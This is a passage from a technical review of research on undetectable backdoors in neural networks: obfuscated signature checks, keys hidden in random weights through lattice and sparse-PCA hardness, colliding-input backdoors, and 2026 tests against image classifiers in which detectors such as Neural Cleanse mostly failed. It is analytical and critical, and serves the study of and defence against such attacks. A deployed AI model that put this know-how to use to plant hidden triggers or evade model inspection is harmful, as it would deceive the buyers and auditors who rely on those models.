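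The paper also describes defences against both versions. A bank could add a little noise to each application, which would change the least significant digits and spoil the seed and signature. For a language model, the defender could use another model to correct the spelling of every prompt, in case deliberate typos carry the hidden bits.

They reply that an attacker could modify the construction to withstand such measures. They compare this to the history of backdoors in cryptographic software, where each defence led to a new attack. They see their contribution as showing that these vulnerabilities exist, and leave the development of practical attacks and defences to others.

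The reply is less well supported than the theorem, since it includes neither a modified construction nor a proof that one would work. The bank could easily defend against the published version. According to the formula, the original model's answer depends only on the leading digits, so the bank could erase the others without changing any ordinary decision. An attacker who moved the trigger into digits that affect the decision would have to make larger changes to the application, which a loan officer might notice.

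### Honest models are not obfuscated

The theorem compares a backdoored model with an honest model that has been through the same obfuscator. Vendors today do not deliver obfuscated models. A bank that received one could not tell whether it had a backdoor, but could see that it was not an ordinary network and refuse it for that reason.

Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest vendors would have good reasons to obfuscate their networks. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source code. A company that now keeps its model on its own servers could hand out an obfuscated copy, and customers would pay for the computing. Obfuscation would also stop customers from reusing parts of the network for other tasks.

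The case for obfuscation is weaker than it looks because it relies on the ideal of a virtual black box, which indistinguishability obfuscation does not guarantee. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a result of Goldwasser and Rothblum that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is as good as any obfuscator can be, but even the best possible one may leave some secrets exposed. Obfuscation also does not protect training data from attacks that use only the model's answers, as Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge. A vendor who wants to protect a model can more simply keep it on a server. The customer then has only black-box access, and the signature construction of 2022 is enough to hide a backdoor.

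### The cost of obfuscation

Kalavasis and colleagues need an obfuscator whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the circuit. They rely on a 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai, which is based on well-studied assumptions and works for all circuits of polynomial size. Its overhead is a general polynomial, not close to linear, and such overhead can be enormous. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* reports that one line of early constructions turned a program of size s into one of size about s^10.92, which later work reduced to s^5. Ignoring constants, a program of size 1,000 would grow to about 10^33 at the original exponent and 10^15 at the reduced one. An image classifier written as a circuit has at least billions of gates, and a billion to the fifth power is 10^45.

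Known limits on the size of obfuscated programs are much milder. *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Lu, Mazor and colleagues, 2026) proves that a secure and efficient obfuscator must add on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit with s gates. For a billion gates, this is roughly 33 million, or 3%, again ignoring constants. The proof assumes that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve all problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Lu and colleagues point out that if such algorithms could, obfuscation would be possible with no extra gates. The backdoor would not benefit, because pseudorandom generators would then no longer be secure.

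There has also been theoretical progress towards this limit. Jain and colleagues showed in 2025 that, for a large class of useful programs, the obfuscated version can be less than twice as long as the original. Their result does not make the obfuscated program fast to run.

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) write in *Diamond iO* that obfuscation "remains far from practical". They start from functional encryption, in which a key reveals only the result of one particular computation on the encrypted data. Earlier schemes turned this into obfuscation by nesting the encryption inside itself for every bit of the input. Diamond iO replaces the nesting with matrix multiplications, which they estimate makes this step at least 2^118 times faster.

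With that bottleneck removed, decryption takes up most of the estimated time for running an obfuscated program, and the improved step accounts for less than 10^(−31) per cent. Even if the improved step took only a nanosecond, the whole run would take more than 10^16 years of computing.

Measurements exist only for tiny cases. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a newsletter from the Zero Knowledge podcast, reports that Diamond iO, developed by the Ethereum Foundation's Machina iO team, can take more than six hours to obfuscate a 4-bit circuit and produce a 50-gigabyte file. Four input bits allow only 16 inputs, so a table of 16 answers would do the same job. The team's software was also incomplete in mid-2025. Suegami (2025) explained in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* that it encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit, left out a required hashing step, and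 used settings that might be less secure than assumed. A complete and secure version would probably need more computing resources.

The team's 2026 roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, sets a target of at least 64 bits and listed progress at 10% early in the year. By comparison, a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, among the smallest researchers use to test classifiers, has 24,576 bits.

The assumptions behind obfuscation are less settled than those behind signatures. The scheme by Jain, Lin and Sahai uses elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break and which came under additional doubt in late 2026. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) observe that all current candidates based on lattices, the obvious alternative, depend on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which are known to be broken. One of these candidates, Diamond iO, relies on an assumption its designers introduced and on a version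 of evasive LWE, an assumption that researchers have attacked in several forms.

Breaking the obfuscator would not necessarily give the defender a trigger. It might expose the check, the stored string and the public key, but the generator would still protect the seed, and the signature scheme the signing key. The bank would then be in the same position as if the signature check had never been disguised.

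Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". They leave open whether cryptographic tools weaker than indistinguishability obfuscation would be enough, and whether the heuristic obfuscation methods that software companies already use could make the backdoor practical. Those methods have no security proof, so the theorem would not apply to a backdoor built with them.

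## Secrets hidden in a network's random weights

Most training algorithms start by drawing random numbers, and an attacker who controls the draw can hide a key in them while following every other step of the algorithm. The finished network has the expected architecture and size, and it contains no separate check that an inspector could recognise. A bank can refuse an obfuscated model because it looks unusual, but it has less reason to refuse a network produced by the training algorithm it asked for, run on its own data.

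Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that such a backdoor can withstand white-box inspection in simple networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, hid a key in the random weights of networks with many layers. Their backdoor has a different effect, and the networks must meet strict conditions. In both cases, the weights that hold the key stay fixed during training. Most modern networks adjust all their weights during training, which might erase a pattern hidden in the initial ones, as Quanta Magazine explained.

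### Random Fourier features

Random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, are a cheap way to train a classifier whose classes have curved boundaries. The classifier turns an input x into m new numbers, called features, and training only has to find a weight for each feature. Feature i is

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here gᵢ is a list of random numbers, one for each number in the input. The inner product ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ multiplies each number in x by the matching number in gᵢ and adds up the results. The phase bᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. Each feature is therefore a wave that runs across the space of inputs with a random direction, spacing and starting point. The classifier adds up the weighted features and answers with the sign of the total:

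h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x)).

In honest training, every number in gᵢ comes independently from a standard Gaussian distribution. The training algorithm adjusts only the weights wᵢ.

### A hidden direction

The lists gᵢ can be pictured as points in space. In a network without the backdoor, they form a round, fuzzy cloud that looks the same from every side. In the backdoored network, the cloud consists of thin parallel layers, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". The layers show up from one direction, but from almost any other they overlap and blur into an ordinary bell curve. In three dimensions, an inspector could turn the cloud until the layers appeared, but in hundreds of dimensions there are far too many directions to try.

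The backdoor key is a vector ω that points across the layers. Its length is such that, for every feature,

⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ ≈ k + ½,

where k is a whole number that can differ from feature to feature. To make a trigger, the attacker adds ω to the input. This moves each wave by some number of whole cycles plus half a cycle. The whole cycles make no difference, and the half cycle turns a peak into a trough, so

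φᵢ(x + ω) ≈ −φᵢ(x).

All the features change sign together, and so does their weighted total. The following example with three features is invented.

| Feature | Weight | Position in the cycle | Value | Shift caused by the key | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 3.5 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.5 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.95 |

The weighted total changes from 1.01 to −1.01, which changes the answer from approval to refusal. The argument doesn't depend on the weights, so the backdoor works with any method of choosing them, including methods designed to make classifiers robust. It can fail only when an input's total is almost zero, because the features only approximately change sign. The theorem rules out this case by assuming that totals are at least a minimum distance from zero.

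### Why detection would solve a lattice problem

The proof of undetectability relies on continuous learning with errors (CLWE), which Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, introduced as a variant of learning with errors, the problem of working out prices from inexact receipts. In the continuous version, the quantities on the receipts are Gaussian random numbers. Each sample consists of a Gaussian vector a and a number

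z = γ⟨a, w⟩ + e mod 1.

The secret w is a direction, γ is a scaling factor, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" keeps only the part after the decimal point. The task is to distinguish such samples from pairs in which z is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of a.

If an inspector had an efficient test for the backdoor, someone with samples of unknown type could use it as follows.

1. Keep only the samples in which z is close to ½, and throw away the z values.
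2. Use the remaining vectors as the fixed random weights of a network, and train it as usual.
3. Run the inspector's test on the network.

If z is independent of a, selecting by z doesn't change the distribution of the vectors, and the network has no backdoor. If the samples contain a secret direction, the selected vectors lie in layers, and the network has a backdoor with the key γw. The inspector's test would therefore distinguish the two types of sample and solve CLWE.

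Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would give a quantum computer an efficient way to solve lattice problems in their hardest cases. The backdoor's security therefore depended on those problems being hard even for quantum computers. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, removed this dependence by showing directly that anyone who can solve CLWE can also solve ordinary learning with errors, so CLWE is hard if certain lattice problems are hard for ordinary computers. They also proved a version of this result for sparse secrets, in which w has only a few nonzero coordinates.

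A sparse secret lets the attacker use a trigger that changes very few numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues hide the layers in a small set of coordinates and leave the rest of the random weights untouched. For an input of d numbers, the trigger changes only d^ε of them, where ε can be any small positive number. But this also confines the hard problem to those few coordinates. If d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the trigger changes two or three numbers. A defender could check all 167 billion sets of three coordinates for layers, and three dimensions offer few directions in which to hide them. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes what happens as the inputs grow without limit. For inputs of realistic size, however, an attacker has to choose between a smaller trigger and a better-hidden one.

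### One trigger exposes the key

The triggered input is the original input plus the key, so anyone who has both inputs can subtract the original to get the key. In the loan example, every customer who buys Snoogle's profile-cleaning service knows their application before and after the change, so they can find the key and add it to other people's applications. The signature construction doesn't have this weakness.

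An auditor who obtained the key could also prove that the backdoor exists. In a network without the backdoor, the inner product of a random gᵢ with the key has roughly a 2% chance of falling within 0.01 of a half-integer. The chance that 100 features all do so is about 10^(−170).

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* describes a further risk for the attacker. If the bank logs its inputs, the log may show the same offset recurring across otherwise unrelated applications. Nobody has yet measured how easily an auditor could find this pattern.

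The same paper reports experiments with small networks of 64 to 128 inputs. In the main test, the backdoored network was right 68.8% of the time and a clean one 68.4%. The key at first changed 87% of the backdoored network's predictions, when under the theorem it should change nearly all of them. The researchers traced the shortfall to a setting too weak for the proof to apply. After they corrected it, the key changed at least 99.8%. Six standard statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the outputs, found no significant difference between backdoored and clean networks.

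These tests are only weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to find. They also showed no difference between two clean networks, which shows that they don't produce false positives, but not that they can detect a real backdoor. None of them included a search for a hidden direction. The secrets occupied only 5 to 40 coordinates, and the researchers stress that they have not shown the problem to be hard at these sizes.

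### The version based on sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues hid a second kind of secret in networks with ReLU features, which replace negative numbers with zero:

φᵢ(x) = max(0, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩).

The network averages these features and answers yes if the average exceeds a threshold. In the backdoored version, the random weights vary slightly more than they should in one secret direction ν, which involves only a few coordinates. In symbols, the attacker draws gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution with covariance

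I + θ · ννᵀ

instead of I, where θ sets the size of the extra variation. Detecting this extra variation is the sparse PCA problem. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to find the direction in which data vary most, but it can miss a slight excess when there are about as many coordinates as data points. Knowing that the direction is sparse would help a defender who could try every small set of coordinates, but there are too many sets. The presumed hardness of sparse PCA rests on that of planted clique, the search for a hidden group of mutual acquaintances.

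To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of ν to the input. The inner products then spread more widely. Since the features cut off the negative ones, the average goes up. For inner products with standard deviation σ, the average feature is

σ / √(2π).

This backdoor can only turn a no into a yes, not the reverse. As with the lattice version, the first trigger reveals its key. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to optimise it and presented it as evidence that the approach extends beyond one kind of network. Choudhary and colleagues have since used sparse PCA to hide backdoors in trained image classifiers.

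### The objection from Christ and Gunn

A backdoor should give its owner a power that other people lack. For networks with random features, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the backdoor key works and that nobody can efficiently detect the backdoor, but they did not prove that the key gives its owner an advantage over outsiders. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them that, in the lattice-based construction, anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

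Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their triggers need much smaller changes than natural adversarial examples, about d^ε compared with √d. But the √d figure comes from a geometric argument that, for any reasonable classifier, a typical input has an adversarial example within roughly that distance. The argument doesn't rule out much closer ones.

The 2026 experiments with random Fourier features support the objection. As a control, the researchers added a random fake key to the inputs, which changed 49% of the predictions. The real key changed nearly all of them, and the researchers took this difference as a sign that the real key is special. But the 49% rate also means that an outsider who can query the network may need only about two random attempts to change an answer.

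A short calculation suggests that the sparse PCA version has a similar problem. For ordinary inputs of length 1, the average feature is about 0.40, so a useful threshold has to be close to that. If θ = 1, a change of length 2 in the secret direction raises the average to about 1.20, but a change of the same length in almost any other direction still raises it to about 0.89, well above the threshold.

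The objection doesn't invalidate the proof of undetectability, but together they imply that an honest network is as fragile as a backdoored one. If an efficient attack worked much more often on the backdoored network, it would serve as a test for the backdoor. A bank using the honest network would therefore have a security problem even if Snoogle had not tampered with anything, and customers would have no need to buy the key. With a signature check, the attacker can start instead from a robust classifier, in which outsiders can't easily find adversarial examples.

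### Colliding inputs and backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues made the comparison with outsiders part of their definition. Their backdoor also does something different. The triggers in the earlier constructions are small changes that alter the answer, whereas theirs are changes that the network hardly registers. A pair of different inputs x and x′ is δ-colliding for a network M if

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ,

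that is, if the two outputs are at most δ apart. Suppose a company uses a network to recognise banned pictures, and treats two pictures as the same if their outputs are close. Someone who can produce collisions at will could make a noticeably different picture count as a match.

The key is a vector z with an entry of +1 or −1 for each number in the input, and the attacker triggers the backdoor on an input x by changing it to x + z. In a picture with brightness values from 0 to 255, this change is almost invisible. The attacker can also add a multiple of z, because ten times the key has only ten times the tiny effect on the first layer.

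The strength of the backdoor is

δ₁ / δ₀,

where δ₀ is the greatest distance between the outputs for an input and its trigger, and δ₁ is a distance that no efficient outsider can get below for any pair of inputs, except with negligible probability. If the key always brings the outputs within 0.001 of each other and outsiders can't get below 0.1, the strength is 100. A strength of 1 or less means that the key has no proven advantage.

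### Statistical undetectability

The lattice-based backdoor of 2022 is only computationally undetectable. With enough features, someone with unlimited computing power could try all directions and see the layers. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds even against such a tester, and this part of their result needs no hardness assumption. They measure the total variation distance between the honest and the backdoored networks,

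½ ∫ |ρ₁(A) − ρ₀(A)| dA,

where ρ₀(A) and ρ₁(A) are the probability densities with which honest and dishonest training produce the weights A. This distance is the greatest advantage that any test can have. For example, a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart, so no test based on a single toss can have an advantage of more than 0.1.

A backdoor is statistically undetectable if the distance approaches zero as the network grows. In one respect this is weaker than the usual cryptographic definition of computational undetectability, because the distance may shrink slowly. An efficient tester might keep an advantage of several per cent in networks of practical size, which the cryptographic definition would not allow for long keys.

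### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem covers networks that meet three constraints.

1. The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a matrix of Gaussian random numbers with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. Training leaves this matrix unchanged.
2. The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much. If two outputs of the first layer are a certain distance apart, the final outputs are between α and β times as far apart, for fixed positive numbers α and β.
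3. The inputs consist of whole numbers from a limited range.

Random compression of the input is an established technique because it shrinks inputs while roughly preserving the distances between them. Pictures and text already consist of whole numbers. The second constraint is more restrictive. The network can't use an ordinary ReLU, which turns all negative numbers into zero and so erases the differences between them. It has to use a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead. No later layer may reduce the number of values either, which rules out the usual final layer of a classifier with ten classes.

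The third constraint is what makes collisions hard to find. If fractions were allowed, anyone could use school algebra to find a change that the first layer turns into exactly zero, since there are more inputs than rows. With whole numbers, the task resembles loading n parcels into two vans so that the vans match in m different measurements, such as weight, volume and value. There are 2^n ways to load the vans. If a random loading matches in any one measurement to within a small tolerance κ with probability of about κ, it matches in all of them with probability of about κ^m. Some loading should therefore succeed as long as κ is at least about

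2^(−n/m).

Ignoring constants, this is about 0.001 with 100 parcels and 10 measurements, while the best known efficient method reaches only about √(m/n), or 0.32. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence, based on the hardness of lattice problems, that efficient algorithms cannot close this gap.

The attacker avoids the search by choosing the loading first and then drawing measurements that fit it. According to the theorem, any efficient training algorithm that meets the constraints has a backdoored counterpart for which, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

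- the total variation distance is at most √(m/n)
- the strength is at least 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · D), where D = β/α is the distortion caused by the later layers.

The bound on the strength assumes that lattice problems are hard. The honest and backdoored algorithms differ only in how they draw the first layer's random weights.

### Why the planted key leaves so little trace

A loading that fits almost perfectly might seem easy to notice. But honest matrices also have such loadings by chance, and usually many of them. Let N(A) be the number of good loadings for a matrix A. Bogdanov and colleagues show that

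ρ₁(A) = ρ₀(A) · N(A) / E[N],

where E[N] is the average number for honest matrices. Planting therefore favours matrices with many good loadings: a matrix with ten becomes twice as likely, relative to honest training, as one with five. If every matrix had the same number, planting would leave no trace at all. Most of the proof consists of showing that the number rarely strays far from its average when m is much smaller than n.

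A simple test can detect the remaining trace by adding up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. In a matrix with nothing planted in it, the sum is mn on average, with a standard deviation of √(2mn). Planting forces one combination of the numbers in each row close to zero, which lowers the average sum by about m, or √(m/(2n)) standard deviations. Bogdanov and colleagues use this test to prove that their bound on the distance is nearly the best possible for the construction.

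### The demonstration on pictures of clothes

To show that a useful network can meet the constraints, Bogdanov and colleagues trained one on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothes in ten categories. The network's first layer reduces each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. The constraints rule out an ordinary classifier, so the network produces an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. A simple classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models.

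The team then added a multiple of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. The network placed the altered picture much closer to the original than it placed another picture of an ankle boot. Before the test, the researchers had to make the pictures greyer so that the key would not push any pixel beyond black or white, which reduced the accuracy to about 86.5%.

They did not calculate the theorem's guarantees for this network, which are very weak at its size. With n = 784 and m = 256, the bound on the distance is √(256/784), or about 0.57, if the unknown constants and logarithmic factors are ignored. This doesn't rule out a test with an advantage of 0.57, which would be a good one. The bound on the strength is at most 2^3.06 / 448, or about 0.02, far below 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the key has any advantage over an outsider's efforts here.

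Fewer rows would improve both figures. The following values for 784 inputs again exclude constants and are calculated as if the later layers caused no distortion.

| Rows in the first layer | Bound on the distance | Bound on the strength |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 270 |
| 28 | 0.19 | 1.8 million |

Real networks do worse than this on strength. The leaky ReLU in the demonstration multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, so each layer can multiply the distortion by 100. Compressing a picture to 28 numbers would probably also reduce accuracy. The distance shrinks slowly, and the network would need 10,000 inputs for every row to reduce it to 0.01.

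The calculation for the sum-of-squares test involves no unknown constants. An honest first layer of this size has an average sum of 200,704 and a backdoored one about 200,448, each with a standard deviation of about 634. A tester who sets the threshold halfway between these averages would be right about 58% of the time. That is weak evidence about a single network, but a regulator who examined 100 networks from one vendor, each with a freshly drawn first layer, could tell with about 98% reliability whether the vendor backdoors all of them.

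### Searching for the planted key

In a separate experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues tested how close outsiders can get to the planted key in practice. They used single random matrices with 100 columns instead of the network for clothes, planted a key in each, and ran three search algorithms. One picks the column with the smallest numbers. The other two come from the 2025 paper on random projections, and the team took the best of 100 runs of each. The table gives the length of the first layer's output for the key and for the best vector each algorithm found. Smaller values mean better collisions.

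| Rows | Planted key | Smallest column | Step-by-step balancing | Rounding an exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^(−10) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^(−10) | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^(−10) | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The best competitor was between 190 million and 390 million times worse than the key. But the planted values are far smaller than any that would occur by chance in matrices of this size with nothing planted in them, so the guarantee of statistical undetectability doesn't apply. Someone with unlimited computing power could recognise these matrices by their unusually good solutions.

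A planted value this small might also help an efficient searcher, because LLL, a classic algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, finds the key if the value is small enough. Bogdanov and colleagues tested LLL on matrices with up to 50 columns to find out how small the value can safely be. They did not expect it to work on larger matrices because of rounding errors. But a defender could reduce these errors by calculating with more digits, and stronger lattice algorithms exist, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a determined searcher could do.

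### What remains open

Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that matrices with extremely small planted values are still computationally undetectable, meaning that only impractically slow tests can recognise them. They have not proved this, but a proof would justify much stronger backdoors at practical sizes. They also suspect that the first layer need not be Gaussian, and ask whether a key could let its owner do more to a network than produce collisions. Neither their theorem nor the 2022 results provide a guarantee for ordinary deep networks, in which training changes every weight.

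The same construction has a benign use as proof of a network's origin. A developer could plant a key, z, during training and publish it later if someone else claimed the network. Anyone could then check the developer's claim by comparing the network's outputs for z and for an input of all zeros. Only the person who drew the first layer's weights should be able to produce a vector that makes the two outputs so close. Publishing z works as proof only once, since other people can then present it as their own. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that someone knows a secret without revealing it, would let the developer prove the claim repeatedly. Bogdanov and colleagues expect this to be practical because the check is so simple.

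## Tests on ordinary image classifiers in 2026

In May 2026, two teams extended the sparse PCA backdoor from networks with random weights to image classifiers trained in the usual way. Choudhary and colleagues prove that no efficient test can detect their backdoor, but the clean model in their proof is artificial. Eggen and colleagues compare their backdoored classifiers with ordinary ones, but only conjecture that the backdoor is undetectable. In both papers the attacker directly changes the weights of a trained classifier, so the limit Kaneko proved for triggers learned from poisoned examples does not apply.

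### Nine combinations of network and dataset

Choudhary and colleagues consider an attacker who publishes a classifier on a model-sharing website. The defender has all the weights, suitable pictures and a description of the attack method, but doesn't know the trigger, the target class or the random numbers the attacker drew.

The team tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), the standard classifier ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer. The Vision Transformer divides a picture into patches and processes them with attention, the mechanism that language models use. The team trained each network on three sets of small pictures: CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object and animal), SVHN (digits from house numbers) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). They repeated each of the nine combinations ten times with different random numbers. The table gives average percentages. The last column shows how often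 the trigger still worked after the defender had trained the classifier's final layers for 20 rounds on a few hundred clean pictures.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success | Attack success after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | above 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
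| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | above 99 |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN | Vision Transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB | Vision Transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

Attack success exceeded 93% for all three networks on CIFAR-10. It was lower on traffic signs and varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points. The same triggers succeeded on only 0.3% to 28.6% of pictures in classifiers without the backdoor, so most of the effect comes from the backdoor.

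The Vision Transformer lost at most 1.4 points of accuracy, while the other two networks lost between 5.9 and 9.1. Further training quickly restored much of the lost accuracy but did not reliably remove the backdoor. The ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one round, but its trigger still worked more than 99% of the time. An owner who watched only accuracy might wrongly conclude that the training had repaired the model.

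### What an advantage of 0.12 means

Choudhary and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and its successors FeatureRE and UNICORN on ten backdoored and ten clean models for each combination. They measured each detector's distinguishing advantage, which is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags. The average was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect detector and 0 is a useless one.

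Suppose a detector with this advantage examines 100 backdoored and 100 clean models, and flags 42 of the backdoored ones and 30 of the clean ones, a difference of 12 percentage points. It is right about 42 backdoored and 70 clean models, or 112 out of 200, compared with about 100 for tossing a coin.

Such a detector would be even less useful on a website where few models have backdoors. If 100 out of 10,000 models had one, the detector would flag 42 of them along with 2,970 clean models, so only about 1.4% of its alarms would be correct. The advantage alone doesn't distinguish this detector from one that flags 12 of the 100 backdoored models and no clean ones. The second detector would miss most backdoors, but all its alarms would be correct.

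The average of 0.12 also hides differences between the three detectors. The following totals combine all nine combinations.

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged, out of 90 | Clean models flagged, out of 90 | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 | 0.21 |

Neural Cleanse flagged slightly more clean models than backdoored ones, yet its average advantage is 0.14 because Choudhary and colleagues ignored the sign of the difference in each combination before averaging. With only ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged a third of all models at random would have an average advantage of about 0.17 by this method. Neural Cleanse therefore did no better than chance.

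FeatureRE flagged almost every ConvNet and none of the other networks, whether or not they had a backdoor. UNICORN did somewhat better than chance. On SVHN it flagged nine of the ten backdoored ResNet-18 models and four of the clean ones, and on traffic signs it flagged five backdoored Vision Transformers and no clean ones. It was no help on several other combinations of dataset and architecture.

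### The theorem and the tested models

Choudhary and colleagues proved that, if sparse PCA is hard, the advantage of any efficient detector approaches zero as the network's layers get wider. In their theorem, the clean model is a copy of the original classifier with random noise added to some of its weights, and the backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus a hidden signal. Adding the data from a sparse PCA problem to a classifier's weights would produce the backdoored model if the data had a hidden direction and the clean model if it didn't, so a detector that could tell the two models apart would also solve the problem.

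Like the other results based on planted clique, the theorem doesn't establish how quickly the advantage shrinks. An attacker can't rely on it much for networks as small as those in the experiments, where a simple accuracy test can expose some backdoored models. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies of ResNet-18 averaged 86.8% accuracy (standard deviation 0.6 points), and the backdoored models averaged 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points). If these results roughly follow bell curves, a tester who flagged every model below 85% would have an advantage of about 0.9, far more than any of the three detectors. The test would not work on the Vision Transformer, whose accuracy barely changed. A buyer also might not know what accuracy to expect, and might mistake a backdoored ResNet-18 for a badly trained one.

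The theorem also requires the hidden signal to be weak compared with the noise. Ignoring constants, the signal in the tested models was hundreds of times stronger than the theorem's threshold. Choudhary and colleagues point out that this ratio did not increase with layer width. They consider this compatible with the theorem's condition, which concerns ever larger networks, but a defender has to judge a network of a particular size.

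The excess matters most if the defender can obtain the original classifier, for example when the attacker has altered a popular model and uploaded it again. The proof covers testers who know the original weights. At the reported strengths, subtracting those weights from a backdoored ResNet-18 or Vision Transformer would leave mostly the hidden signal in the altered layer, with noise making up less than a tenth of the difference. Choudhary and colleagues recovered the hidden direction by a similar subtraction, using the noisy copy, when they checked a different assumption.

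### A backdoor along a direction the network has learned

Eggen and colleagues observe that a classifier that can tell ships from trucks must already have an internal direction that leads from one to the other. Their backdoor strengthens such a direction, whereas the earlier constructions add a random one. A defender who found an unusually strong direction would have to decide whether someone had planted it or the network had learned it from the data.

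The tests used ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three medical image datasets, showing blood cells, skin lesions and tissue samples. Each backdoor makes the classifier mistake one class for another, for example a ship for a truck, or a melanoma for a harmless skin growth. The tests covered sixteen combinations of network, dataset and class pair, each repeated ten times.

The triggers worked on 85% to 100% of pictures in the backdoored classifiers, with an average of 93%. In the clean classifiers, the same triggers worked on an average of 53%. The difference varied greatly between combinations. The backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89% for one pair of blood cells in the Vision Transformer, but only from 91% to 95% for cars mistaken for trucks. The team designed the triggers for the backdoored models, so triggers designed for the clean ones could probably exceed the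 53% average. Christ and Gunn's objection to the lattice-based backdoor therefore applies here too, because the backdoor may let its owner do little that an outsider couldn't do with an adversarial example.

Eggen and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. This is fair for most of the Vision Transformers, which lost at most 3 percentage points, but ResNet18 lost up to 9 points, falling from 93% to 84% on one of the tissue tasks.

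### The five defences

Three of the defences try to damage the backdoor by altering the weights, and the team allowed each to reduce clean accuracy by up to about 5%. Fine-pruning removes weights that are inactive on clean pictures and then trains the network further. Clipping limits the size of the largest weights, and noise injection adds random numbers to the weights. The other two defences, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, try to reconstruct the trigger. SmoothInv works from a single picture.

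| Defence | Result over the sixteen combinations |
|---|---|
| Pruning, the first step of fine-pruning | Attack success of 44% to 100%, average 88% |
| Clipping | Attack success of 35% to 100%, average 82% |
| Noise injection | Attack success of 55% to 100%, average 83% |
| Neural Cleanse | Did not identify the target class in any combination |
| SmoothInv | Did not reliably separate the target class from the others |

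Eggen and colleagues conclude that none of the defences neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. They limited the further training in the full version of fine-pruning to five rounds. They acknowledge that enough further training would remove the backdoor, since it would amount to retraining the model.

The conclusion is too strong for some combinations. In one ResNet18 that classified blood cells, clipping reduced attack success from 90% to 54%, while clean accuracy fell only from 97% to 96%. The trigger worked 49% of the time on the classifier without the backdoor, so clipping removed nearly all of the backdoor's contribution. The defences had little effect in other combinations, and pruning sometimes made the attack more successful.

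The failure of Neural Cleanse is also limited evidence, because Eggen and colleagues used its default form, which can miss triggers that, like these, only have to work on pictures of one class. Searching each ordered pair of classes separately would take 90 searches for ten classes, which is feasible, but they don't report trying it. SmoothInv failed even though the team made its task easier than a real defender's by giving it pictures from the affected class.

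### Why undetectability remains a conjecture

The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues for sparse PCA requires a secret direction chosen at random, and weights that would follow a known bell-curve distribution without the backdoor. The backdoor of Eggen and colleagues meets neither condition. Its direction depends on the two classes, so a defender who suspects a particular pair can estimate it. And nobody knows exactly how the weights of trained networks are distributed.

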